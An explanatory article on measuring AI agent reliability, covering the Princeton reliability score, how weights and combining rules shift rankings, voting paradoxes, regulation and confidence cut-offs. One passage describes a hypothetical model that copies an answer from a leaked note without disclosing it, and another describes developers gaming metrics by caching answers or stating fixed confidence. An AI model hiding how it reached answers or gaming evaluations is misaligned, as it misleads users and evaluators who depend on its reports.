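The Brier score therefore carries a third of the total weight, and outcome consistency carries a ninth. Calibration and AUROC count only through their effect on the Brier score. The researchers describe these choices as defaults that users can change.

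The combined score excludes safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose almost nothing in an average. Safety is a hard constraint instead, so good consistency can't make up for a decline in safety. The safety score is itself an average, though, with each violation given a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks and one that commits a minor violation in 4% both score 0.99, so a user would need to look at severity and frequency separately.

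The team tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on GAIA and τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Progress also differed between the components. Calibration improved, and the newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the customer-service tasks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Robustness to tool faults and changed formats was already near its maximum for most models, so it had little room to improve.

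The overall score rises slowly partly because of its scale. An agent that always states 50% confidence gets 0.75 for predictability, and most robustness scores are above 0.9. On the Princeton team's leaderboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, overall scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Comparing how fast the overall score and accuracy rise is therefore weaker evidence than the component results, such as the persistently low outcome consistency.

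The leaderboard also shows that measures with equal weights can differ in how much they affect the combined score. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published scores of the 15 agents.

| Score | Lowest to highest | Correlation with accuracy | Share of the variance in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69–0.84 | 0.54 | 15% |
| Predictability | 0.43–0.84 | 0.93 | 70% |
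| Robustness | 0.84–0.99 | 0.31 | 14% |
| Overall | 0.69–0.87 | 0.92 | |

Predictability has a nominal weight of one third in the overall score but accounts for about 70% of the differences between agents' scores, because it varies far more than the other two dimensions. It also follows accuracy closely, at least partly because of the Brier score's uncertainty term. The overall score therefore ranks these agents in much the same order as accuracy would, even though it is meant to measure something else.

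Replacing the Brier score with AUROC, which the same leaderboard reports, would change the ranking considerably. The most accurate agent, which gets 80% of tasks right, would fall from third place to a tie for eighth with an agent that gets 28% right. Neither version is wrong, but someone who uses an agent's confidence to decide which results to check may care more about AUROC.

Agents with very different accuracy can also get the same overall score on a single benchmark. On GAIA, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists a score of 0.82 for both an agent with 26% accuracy and one with 76%. The weaker agent fails on mostly the same tasks each time and scores almost as well as the stronger one for predictability. A measure of dependability should allow this, but few buyers would treat the two agents as interchangeable, so the score is of little use without the accuracy figure.

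An early version of the Princeton score contained a rescaling error. The formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task on which an agent's results were not unanimous, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored the same as one with an even chance of success. The current formula, given earlier, gives the two agents different scores. The Princeton team credits four readers with independently finding the error, which they could do because the team had published its formula.

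Neither the CRS nor the Princeton score includes faithfulness, so a model can score well on the Princeton measure without revealing how it gets its answers. The earlier chemistry model, for example, copies a guessed answer from a leaked note and never mentions the note. It is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, so its Brier score is 0.16 and its predictability is 0.84. If its actions and costs never varied and nothing disturbed its access to the note, it would score 1 on both consistency and robustness, and its overall Princeton score would be about 0.95, higher than that of any of the 15 real agents. Its CRS would be only 0.67, but that is because its constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, not because it leaves out the note. Adding a faithfulness component would be difficult because existing faithfulness metrics have done poorly when researchers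 tested them on cases with known answers.

### How much the weights and the combining rule matter

Changing the weights often affects the ranking less than one might expect. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored seven models on 975 questions for correctness, consistency, robustness, efficiency, stability of the reasoning text, and coherence (neighbouring steps don't contradict each other). They combined the six scores using seven sets of weights designed for purposes such as medical triage and legal work. Six sets gave the same order, with Claude Haiku 4.5 first and Microsoft's small Phi-2 last. The seventh, which put half the weight on efficiency, swapped two close pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed DeepSeek-V3 by 0.662 to 0.657, and Phi-2 passed Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.460 to 0.459.

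The researchers had found much larger reversals before they corrected two scoring errors that made the weights seem to matter more than they did. Their program had marked "25" correct when the answer was 5, because "25" contains a "5", and it had treated the same answer worded two ways as inconsistent.

The stable ranking doesn't show that the index is valid, because four of its six components largely measure the same thing. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, correctness correlated at 0.93 with consistency and 0.92 with efficiency. Efficiency was bound to follow correctness because its formula gives zero for any wrong answer. Robustness correlated with correctness at 0.63, partly because the researchers measured it only on questions the model had first answered correctly. With equal weights, these four components make up two-thirds of the total, and moving weight between them can't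 change the ranking much.

Coherence was the only component with no significant correlation with any other. A one-sentence response automatically gets a perfect coherence score because it has no second step to contradict the first. Phi-2 had the lowest correctness of the seven models, 0.43, and the highest coherence, 0.86. Şenol and colleagues caution that a high coherence score means only that their program detected no contradiction between neighbouring steps, so the reasoning may still be unsound.

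The combining rule can matter more when a model's scores vary widely across measures. In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) tested 42 small models that process both images and text. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of seven components, including accuracy, counting, resistance to questions with false premises, and whether the model keeps a correct answer when a user pushes back. Using the arithmetic mean instead moved some models up to ten places in the ranking.

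Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.37 and 0.84 on six of the components but only 0.08 on resisting pressure. Its arithmetic mean of 0.55 is above GPT-5 nano's 0.52, but its harmonic mean of 0.31 is well below GPT-5 nano's 0.45.

Giving the weakest component the most weight also makes the combined score very sensitive to how the evaluator defines that component. The pressure test ended as soon as a model changed its answer, and many models did so when the user had only expressed doubt. When Park and Kim counted as failures only the cases where a model adopted a specific wrong answer suggested by the user, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on this component rose from 0.08 to 0.78. That would double its harmonic mean to about 0.61. They treat the new figure as an upper bound because a model that changed its answer early never received the wrong suggestion.

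Despite these shifts, the rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.94 for every combining rule and set of weights the researchers tried, as long as they kept every component. With 42 models, a correlation of 0.94 still allows a typical shift of about four places. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know which models are broadly good, but it could change which of two closely ranked models they choose. Removing resistance to pressure lowered the correlation to 0.89, so in this case the choice of components affected the ranking more than the way they were combined.

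Park and Kim chose the harmonic mean because it gave the ranking that was hardest to predict from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.87 for the arithmetic mean. A lower correlation suggests that the score captures something accuracy doesn't, but random noise would lower it too. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the score predicts how models perform in use.

Rankings on other benchmarks also change only in part when the scoring changes. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run simulated online shops, found the same top four and the same last place under three sets of weights, with some reordering in the middle. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, got the same order from four sets of weights when it averaged over all sessions, but second to fourth place depended on which sessions it averaged.

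If one model is at least as good as another on every component and better on at least one, no set of positive weights can rank it lower, and neither can any of the means in the earlier table. The ranking is open to dispute only when each model is better on some component, and it changes most easily when the trade-offs are large. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), a paper on national wellbeing, gives the extreme example of a country with a high income and almost no environmental performance. The country ranked first under a method that derives weights from statistical patterns in the data, and last or nearly last under most of the methods that limit how far one strength can offset a weakness.

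An evaluator can show how much a ranking depends on such choices. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, recalculated its results with 47 alternative models that varied choices such as the weights, the rescaling and the combining rule. It used these models to give each country a range of ranks. Salla and colleagues or Princeton could do the same with their component scores, so that readers could tell a clear lead from one that depends on a particular formula.

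## The case for and against a single reliability score

A range of ranks shows how much a composite score depends on its formula, but not whether evaluators should publish one. Even Rabanser and colleagues, who compute an overall score, advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter most for their application.

### Arguments for one number

Buyers and regulators eventually have to make a single decision, such as which system to buy or whether to approve one. Anyone who bases that decision on six measures has weighed them against each other, even if only by feel, and a written formula for combining them lets other people inspect the weighting. Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* that leaderboard rankings already inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise.

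But making a decision doesn't require a score that everyone shares. A hospital and a games studio can weight the same measures differently to suit their needs, whereas a published total uses the same weights for both. A regulator who only has to approve or reject a system doesn't need a ranking.

A fixed formula also limits selective reporting. Suppose 15 equally good models take a test with twelve unrelated measures, and luck alone decides which model leads on each. Each model has a 56% chance of coming top on at least one measure (1 − (14/15)¹²), and its developer can put that one in the press release. A total defined in advance leaves less room for this. In *New Paper*, a post about the Princeton score, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they chose their metrics before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice.

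This benefit comes from deciding in advance what developers must report, so a fixed list of measures that every developer had to report in full would work equally well. Even with a single score, developers can still choose which results to report. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that gives each model one headline score.

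One number is also easy to plot over time. The Princeton group plans to launch a reliability index, which it hopes will push researchers and companies to work on reliability. One chart of reliability rising slowly while accuracy rises quickly makes the need for that work clear faster than twelve separate charts would.

People can read too much into the slope. In the same post, Rabanser and colleagues point out that extending the current straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this will happen, because they expect each further step, such as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, to be about equally hard. On that view, agents would never quite reach 100%, but a few years of data can't easily distinguish the two forecasts. A total can also stay flat while its components move in opposite directions, as calibration and discrimination did for some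 of the newest models on GAIA.

### Arguments against one number

An average can hide a model's weaknesses, including dangerous ones, behind its strengths. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Some of these test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did better on one kind tended to do worse on the other. A model that refuses everything would score 1 on the first kind and 0 on the second, and a model that refuses nothing would score the reverse. Both would average 0.5, as would a model that gets half of each right, so a hospital choosing a model couldn't distinguish between the three by their averages.

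Defenders of composites can change the combining rule. The geometric mean gives both extreme models zero and the middling one 0.5, although it still doesn't distinguish between the two extremes. Defenders can also report the dangerous component separately from the total, as the Princeton score does with safety. That answers the objection, but only by conceding that users need at least two numbers.

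Rare disasters are easily hidden in an average score, so engineers set a separate limit for them. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is kept separate from measures such as punctuality. Reporting safety separately stops an average from hiding disasters that occur during testing, but a test may not produce any. The Princeton team's basic τ-bench test ran each agent five times on 26 tasks. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster on each run would get through all 130 runs without one about 88% of the time.

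The right weights depend on how an agent is used. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents whose work a person reviews from agents whose work takes effect directly. A programmer may accept a coding assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten, because she reads its suggestions before using them. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds unattended, so no single set of weights suits both cases. The usual reply is that published weights are only defaults, since evaluators can release the components and let users change the weights, and that moderate changes often leave the rankings intact. This is a fair point, but most people will probably see only the default ranking.

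A published score also becomes a target. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for the metrics without fixing the underlying failures, which would create a false sense of security. A developer could easily raise consistency by storing answers to common requests, or lower calibration error by training a model to state its average accuracy every time. In an equally weighted average, a point gained on the easiest component counts as much as a point gained on the hardest, so developers will tend to work on the easiest components.

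But this objection applies to any published measure, including each column of a detailed profile. Faking a high composite score at least requires faking several measures. The Princeton team recommends tests that generate fresh versions of each task, with renamed fields, reordered data and injected faults. Such tests would make gaming harder whether or not anyone combined the results into a single score. And if a measure is good, developers should be trying to improve their scores on it.

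### Letting the measures vote

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights could treat each metric as a voter, so that one model beats another if it ranks higher on more metrics. The metrics don't need a common scale, so accuracy in percent can be counted alongside time in seconds. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on HELM MMLU, a set of public results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. The results cover speed and length of output as well as accuracy. On formal logic, three of the models compared as follows.

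| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. A majority vote across these three measures therefore ranks the models in a circle, the same paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described for human voters in 1785.

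Averaging the ranks prevents circular rankings, but adding a model can then change the order of the others. On high school world history, Gordienko and colleagues averaged the ranks of the 15 most accurate models, and Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15. Claude dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of these models had changed. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and did not change GPT-3.5's.

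In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such trouble. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule that works from rankings alone can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- The result is a complete ranking with no circles.
- If every metric puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the metrics rank those two, not on how they rank a third.
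- No single metric always decides the outcome.

Gordienko and colleagues found a circle in 51 of the 57 subjects, and in 44 they found a reversal after adding a less accurate model. A subject counted if the search found even one example, so these counts make the problem look worse than it is. The search for circles covered up to about 30,000 combinations of three metrics and three models in each subject. In a separate analysis of 198,702 sets of rankings, majority voting gave a coherent result 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

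The researchers reply to pessimists that Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every conceivable set of rankings, and real metrics don't produce every conceivable set. It helps if the rankings are single-peaked, which means the models can be placed in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. On the subject of human aging, for example, the line runs from a later version of GPT-4 through an earlier version to GPT-3.5. The model at one end ranks first for accuracy, the one at the other end for speed, and the one in the middle for shortness of output. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting is coherent for single-peaked rankings if the number of voters is odd. Here the three metrics are the voters, and the earlier GPT-4 beats each rival by two to one.

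Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and found that the rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them (41%). Many of these 1,426 combinations used metrics that barely differ. The condition held in 411 of the 415 combinations where every metric was a variant of matching the answer key, but in only 1,015 of the 3,071 (33%) where the metrics included speed or length. Calibration, consistency and faithfulness differ from one another far more than four ways of matching an answer do, so 33% is probably the better guide for reliability scores.

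Majority voting can still give a coherent result when rankings are not single-peaked. With one accuracy metric plus speed and length, only 40% of the sets of rankings were single-peaked, but voting gave a coherent result in 81%. With three metrics, the share of coherent results fell from 98% for three models to 80% for nine, and a public leaderboard may list dozens of models.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a weighted average, because it applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A ranking shows that GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 on formal logic, but not that the gap was 16 percentage points. A weighted average of scores on fixed, comparable scales uses the size of the gaps. It gives each model a number, so the resulting ranking can't be circular, and adding a new model doesn't change the numbers of the existing ones. But the evaluator has to decide how much calibration is worth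 a given amount of consistency, a judgment that voting avoids.

The scale for each component must not depend on which models are tested. The Composite Reliability Score rescales calibration by the worst model in the test, so adding a model can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose model X has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 and a robustness of 0.5, and model Y has an ECE of 0.06 and a robustness of 0.8. If only these two are tested, their calibration components are 0.67 and 0, and X has the higher average of the two components, 0.58 to 0.40. If a model with an ECE of 0.5 is added, the calibration components of X and Y become 0.96 and 0.88, and Y leads by 0.84 to 0.73.

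### Whether the measures share one property

The main statistical argument for a single number is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. If one underlying ability drives all the results, an average of many noisy measures will estimate it better than any one measure. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Zhu found 79% for twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model one capability number and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well.

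These are mostly tests of how much a model gets right, so they support a single capability score far more directly than a single reliability score. Even for capability, one number leaves something out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Zhu's statistical test favored keeping only one factor. But with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, three factors predicted scores on held-out benchmarks of paid work better than one did, an improvement of about 4% of a benchmark's variance. One factor predicted better with methods that use decision trees.

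The common factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% once reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

It's also unclear what the common factor represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks and found one factor behind 72% of the shared variation. Larger models scored higher on it, and the paper interprets it as a stand-in for size rather than an ability. Its alternative method treats size as a cause of several abilities and gives two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%). This method predicted performance on held-out tasks with less error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47),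 but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70% of the difference.

The study also found almost the same three factors without including size, by converting accuracy to a scale that stretches differences near chance and near 100%. The number of abilities found therefore depends partly on how the analyst scales the scores, which makes it harder to use factor analysis to settle whether one number is enough.

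Psychologists use a more demanding test, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out in 1959. Measures of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, two measures of calibration should rank models similarly, and neither should rank them exactly as accuracy does. The Princeton predictability score follows accuracy so closely that its discriminant validity looks poor. Faithfulness metrics that disagree about the same chains of thought have weak convergent validity.

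Desai and colleagues applied this idea to 48 of their benchmarks, after dropping some that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with each other, but about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently from others with the same label, and some of those correlations were negative. Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, than if they were meant to measure the same concept. The estimated effect of format was about twice as large.

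One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a sample question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. A composite score that used BBQ accuracy to measure fairness could therefore count reasoning twice.

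*Measuring what Matters*, a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, found that only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to. It also found that 35% compared their benchmark with others that measure similar things, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and 61% of benchmarks treated what they measured as a combination of several abilities. The review recommends measuring these abilities separately, although it accepts that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate. It covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may differ.

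Defenders of composites reasonably answer that a score can be useful without measuring a single property. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, which need not correlate with each other. A reliability score could likewise summarize several things that matter rather than measure one hidden trait, and low correlations between its components would then be no objection. But its designers would have to justify each component and weight by some outcome people care about, such as serious mistakes, since they could no longer appeal to a common property.

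### Tasks with several right answers

Totals can also mislead when they mix tasks that have one right answer with tasks that have many. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reference answer before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, because the question settles the answer. It is lower for a poem, because the prompt leaves many good poems open. Majumdar proves that if evaluators mark such tasks by exact match with one randomly drawn reference, models' scores can't correlate perfectly between two runs of the test. Strong results on arithmetic can then mask a noisy ranking on writing.

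The proof shows only that the correlation is below 1. It could be 0.999, and a longer test would usually bring it closer to 1. A lasting bias in the answer key is a bigger problem. For example, a test might have 500 sums and 500 requests for an email subject line, where each request has two equally good answers but the key lists only one. Model P gets every sum right and picks between the two good subject lines at random, so it scores about 75%. Model Q gets only 90% of the sums right, but it happens to write in the key's style and matches it 70% of the time, so it scores 80%, higher than P, which made no mistakes.

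A composite reliability score would penalize P several times. Two runs of P agree on only half of the subject lines, so it looks inconsistent. If P correctly gives a 95% probability that its subject line is acceptable, it looks badly overconfident. Averaging more components doesn't help when they all depend on the same faulty marking.

The objection is much weaker when graders can recognise every acceptable answer. Many different programs can satisfy the same specification, for example, but Majumdar notes that the ceiling for coding is 1 if evaluators accept any program that passes the tests. When graders can't recognise every acceptable answer, evaluators should at least report open-ended tasks separately.

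### Whether accuracy will make reliability redundant

Some people think the dispute will soon be moot, because a model that is always right is also consistent. The two measures start to converge well before accuracy is perfect. At 99% accuracy, an agent's outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.96. Developers are already working hard on accuracy, so perhaps reliability won't need separate work.

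Rabanser and colleagues think current agents are far from that limit. They expect this to continue because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve.

In their post, they say they think accuracy in high-stakes autonomous work has to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stops mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. If a company's agent handles 10,000 refunds a day with 99% accuracy, it gets 100 wrong every day, and it matters a great deal whether those are all of one recognisable type. At 99.999% accuracy, it gets one wrong every ten days, and an employee can look into each of them.

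The figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and 95% might be plenty for recommending films. The objection does apply to the parts of the Princeton score that depend on accuracy, outcome consistency and the Brier score, which will become less informative as agents improve. It doesn't apply to the underlying questions, because a user still wants to know which 1% of answers to check, and faithfulness needs separate testing however accurate a model is.

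### Alternatives to one score

The table shows four invented agents, and suppose that a company wants one of them to handle refunds.

| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

B has the highest mean, by less than 0.01. The company could ignore the mean and read the other three columns as a profile. A profile keeps every score and shows that B's weak point is consistency, but it takes more work to read. Readers can manage three columns but not twelve metrics on several benchmarks, and busy readers may rely on whichever column they understand best.

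The company can rule out agents by dominance without choosing weights. D is worse than each of the others on every measure, so the company can drop it whatever its priorities are. However, dominance rarely narrows the choice to one agent. If the measures were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen agents would beat the other on all three measures 25% of the time, but on all of twelve measures only 0.05% of the time. Real measures are often correlated, which makes dominance more common, but most agents will still remain candidates when the list of measures is long.

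Minimum thresholds work well for weaknesses that nothing can offset. If the company requires at least 0.75 for both consistency and robustness, only C qualifies. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a restricted trial into real use. But with a minimum of 0.75, a score of 0.74 fails and 0.76 passes, even when the gap is well within the noise of the test. Thresholds also don't distinguish between scores above the minimum.

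If the company sets its own weights, with half on consistency and a quarter on each of the others, A scores highest, at 0.83. This is the most flexible approach and the easiest to abuse, because a manager who already prefers A can look for weights that favour it. Choosing the weights before seeing the results would reduce that risk.

Majority voting gives no winner here, since B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. For such cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, which here is all three. They tested the procedure on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results, using accuracy and two measures of computing time. Voting gave a coherent ranking on 40 datasets. On another 21 it gave a clear winner but no coherent ranking of the rest, and on 18 of the remaining 19 it ruled out at least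 one model.

These methods serve different purposes, so a buyer can use several in turn. It makes sense to apply thresholds for intolerable failures first, then discard any agent that another dominates, and only then debate weights. Two or three candidates may then remain, and the trade-offs between them will be concrete enough to discuss. A public composite score can help a buyer decide which agents to consider, but it is a poor substitute for these steps.

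### What the EU and NIST ask developers to report

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American framework calls for a composite reliability score. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figures and doesn't mention calibration or the faithfulness of a model's reasoning.

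The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, lists "valid and reliable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It recommends that organisations demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and document how far the results apply beyond the test conditions. Each organisation chooses its own metrics and decides what level of risk is acceptable.

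Both documents call for something closer to a profile of separate scores than a single total. But they leave so much open that two developers could comply fully and still report figures that can't be compared. A shared list of measures with fixed definitions would solve that problem without requiring agreement on how to weight them.

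## From a score to an error rate: thresholds and statistical guarantees

Once a company has chosen a system, it has to decide which of the system's answers to use without checking them. The usual method is selective prediction, in which the company accepts answers whose confidence is at or above a cut-off and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

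### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose an agent decides 1,000 refund requests and gets 100 wrong. A person reviews every decision scored below the cut-off and corrects any mistakes. Each review costs $2, and each missed mistake costs $20.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1% | $1,280 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% | $1,040 |
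| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% | $1,200 |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | $2,000 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 raises selective risk only to 5%, but 28 of the 200 extra decisions (14%) are wrong. Since a review costs $2 and a mistake costs $20, a review pays for itself when the chance of a mistake is above 10%, so a person should check those 200. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they caught only half, a review would pay for itself only above 20%, and 0.80 would become the cheapest cut-off in the table.

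A risk–coverage curve shows every possible cut-off, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots one for software that keeps its most confident readings of cervical smears and defers the rest. The curve starts at the left with only the most confident answer and ends at the right with all the answers, where selective risk equals the overall error rate.

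The refund agent's curve climbs from 1% error at 40% coverage to 10% at full coverage. If the agent's confidence perfectly separated right decisions from wrong ones, the curve would stay at zero until 90% coverage. If its confidence carried no information, the curve would be roughly flat at 10%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses a flat line like this as its baseline, obtained by rejecting answers in random order.

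### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N answers with no tied confidences:

AURC = (1/N) · Σ_i (mistakes among the i most confident answers / i)

A smaller area under the risk-coverage curve is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area estimates the selective risk of someone who picks a level of coverage at random. A company picks its coverage deliberately, so the model with the smaller area may be the wrong choice.

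Suppose two models, Edge and Middle, each give ten answers, two of them wrong. Edge's wrong answers are its most and least confident, while Middle's are its fifth and sixth most confident.

| Model | AURC | Selective risk at 40% coverage | Selective risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.30 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0% | 25% |

Middle has half the area of Edge, but a company that accepts 80% of answers would see twice as many mistakes with Middle. AUROC doesn't distinguish the models, because it is 0.5 for both.

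The area also gives a lot of weight to the most confident mistakes. Among 1,000 answers, a mistake in the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in the 500th. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where this reversed a comparison between two image-recognition systems on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One system was more accurate and better at ranking its answers, but AURC favoured the other because the first made a few very confident mistakes. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so errors in the answer key can also distort this measure.

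Traub and colleagues propose averaging a different quantity, the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong. For the refund agent at a cut-off of 0.90, that share is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The area under this new curve depends only on accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with this measure, the top three of 13 confidence methods changed on five of six image datasets. The new measure is fairer for comparing methods in general, but it gives Edge and Middle the same score, so a company can't use it to choose between them at 80% coverage. A company that knows its cut-off should compare the models' selective risk at that point, or the number of answers it can accept from each model without exceeding the highest error rate it will tolerate.

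### Why a promised error rate needs more than a good ranking

The risk–coverage curve depends only on how answers rank by confidence. A team that can review 400 of every 1,000 answers needs only a good ranking, because it can review the 400 least confident ones. A company that promises customers an error rate of at most 2% also has to know the error rate among answers above its confidence cut-off. It can't rely on a cut-off of 98% confidence, because models' stated confidence can be far from their accuracy. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that a system needs both discrimination and calibration when a confidence threshold determines whether it acts, abstains or asks for help.

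The company therefore has to calibrate the cut-off on its own data, by checking a sample of real answers and calculating the error rate at different cut-offs. Choosing the lowest cut-off that meets the target in the sample can be misleading, because a cut-off can meet the target by luck. Suppose the target is 5% and the true error rate is 6% at every cut-off. There is a 29% chance that the 20 most confident answers in the sample contain no mistakes, and each additional cut-off the company tries is another chance to meet the target by luck.

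*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which an earlier published rule of this kind misses its target. With a 5% target, the rule uses a running total that falls by 0.05 for each right answer accepted and rises by 0.95 for each wrong one. It picks the lowest cut-off at which the total is −1 or less. Because the total moves up and down, a low cut-off can pass after stricter ones have failed.

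The replacement method starts from a cut-off found to be safe on separate data, and lowers it to admit only a limited number of extra answers. On three question-answering datasets, it accepted more answers than the starting cut-off alone, but it was very conservative when the safety margin was small.

A simpler approach is to choose the cut-off on one sample and test it on another. If 12 of 600 accepted answers in the second sample are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 3.2%. The company therefore has good grounds to promise an error rate of no more than 3.2%, but not 2%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes an existing method, COIN, that uses upper bounds like this one to set cut-offs.

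### The reliability level

In February 2026, Mouzouni proposed a "reliability level", a single number for each combination of system and task. It requires no access to the model's internals:

1. Ask the system the same question K times, for example ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing and take the most common one.
3. Have a person mark that answer right or wrong, and repeat this for n questions. Mouzouni suggests 50 to 100.
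4. Divide the number of right answers by n + 1.

If 94 of 100 answers are right, the reliability level is 94/101, or 0.931. This is the same as adding one more question and counting it as wrong. The human check catches errors that the model repeats across runs, which agreement between runs would miss.

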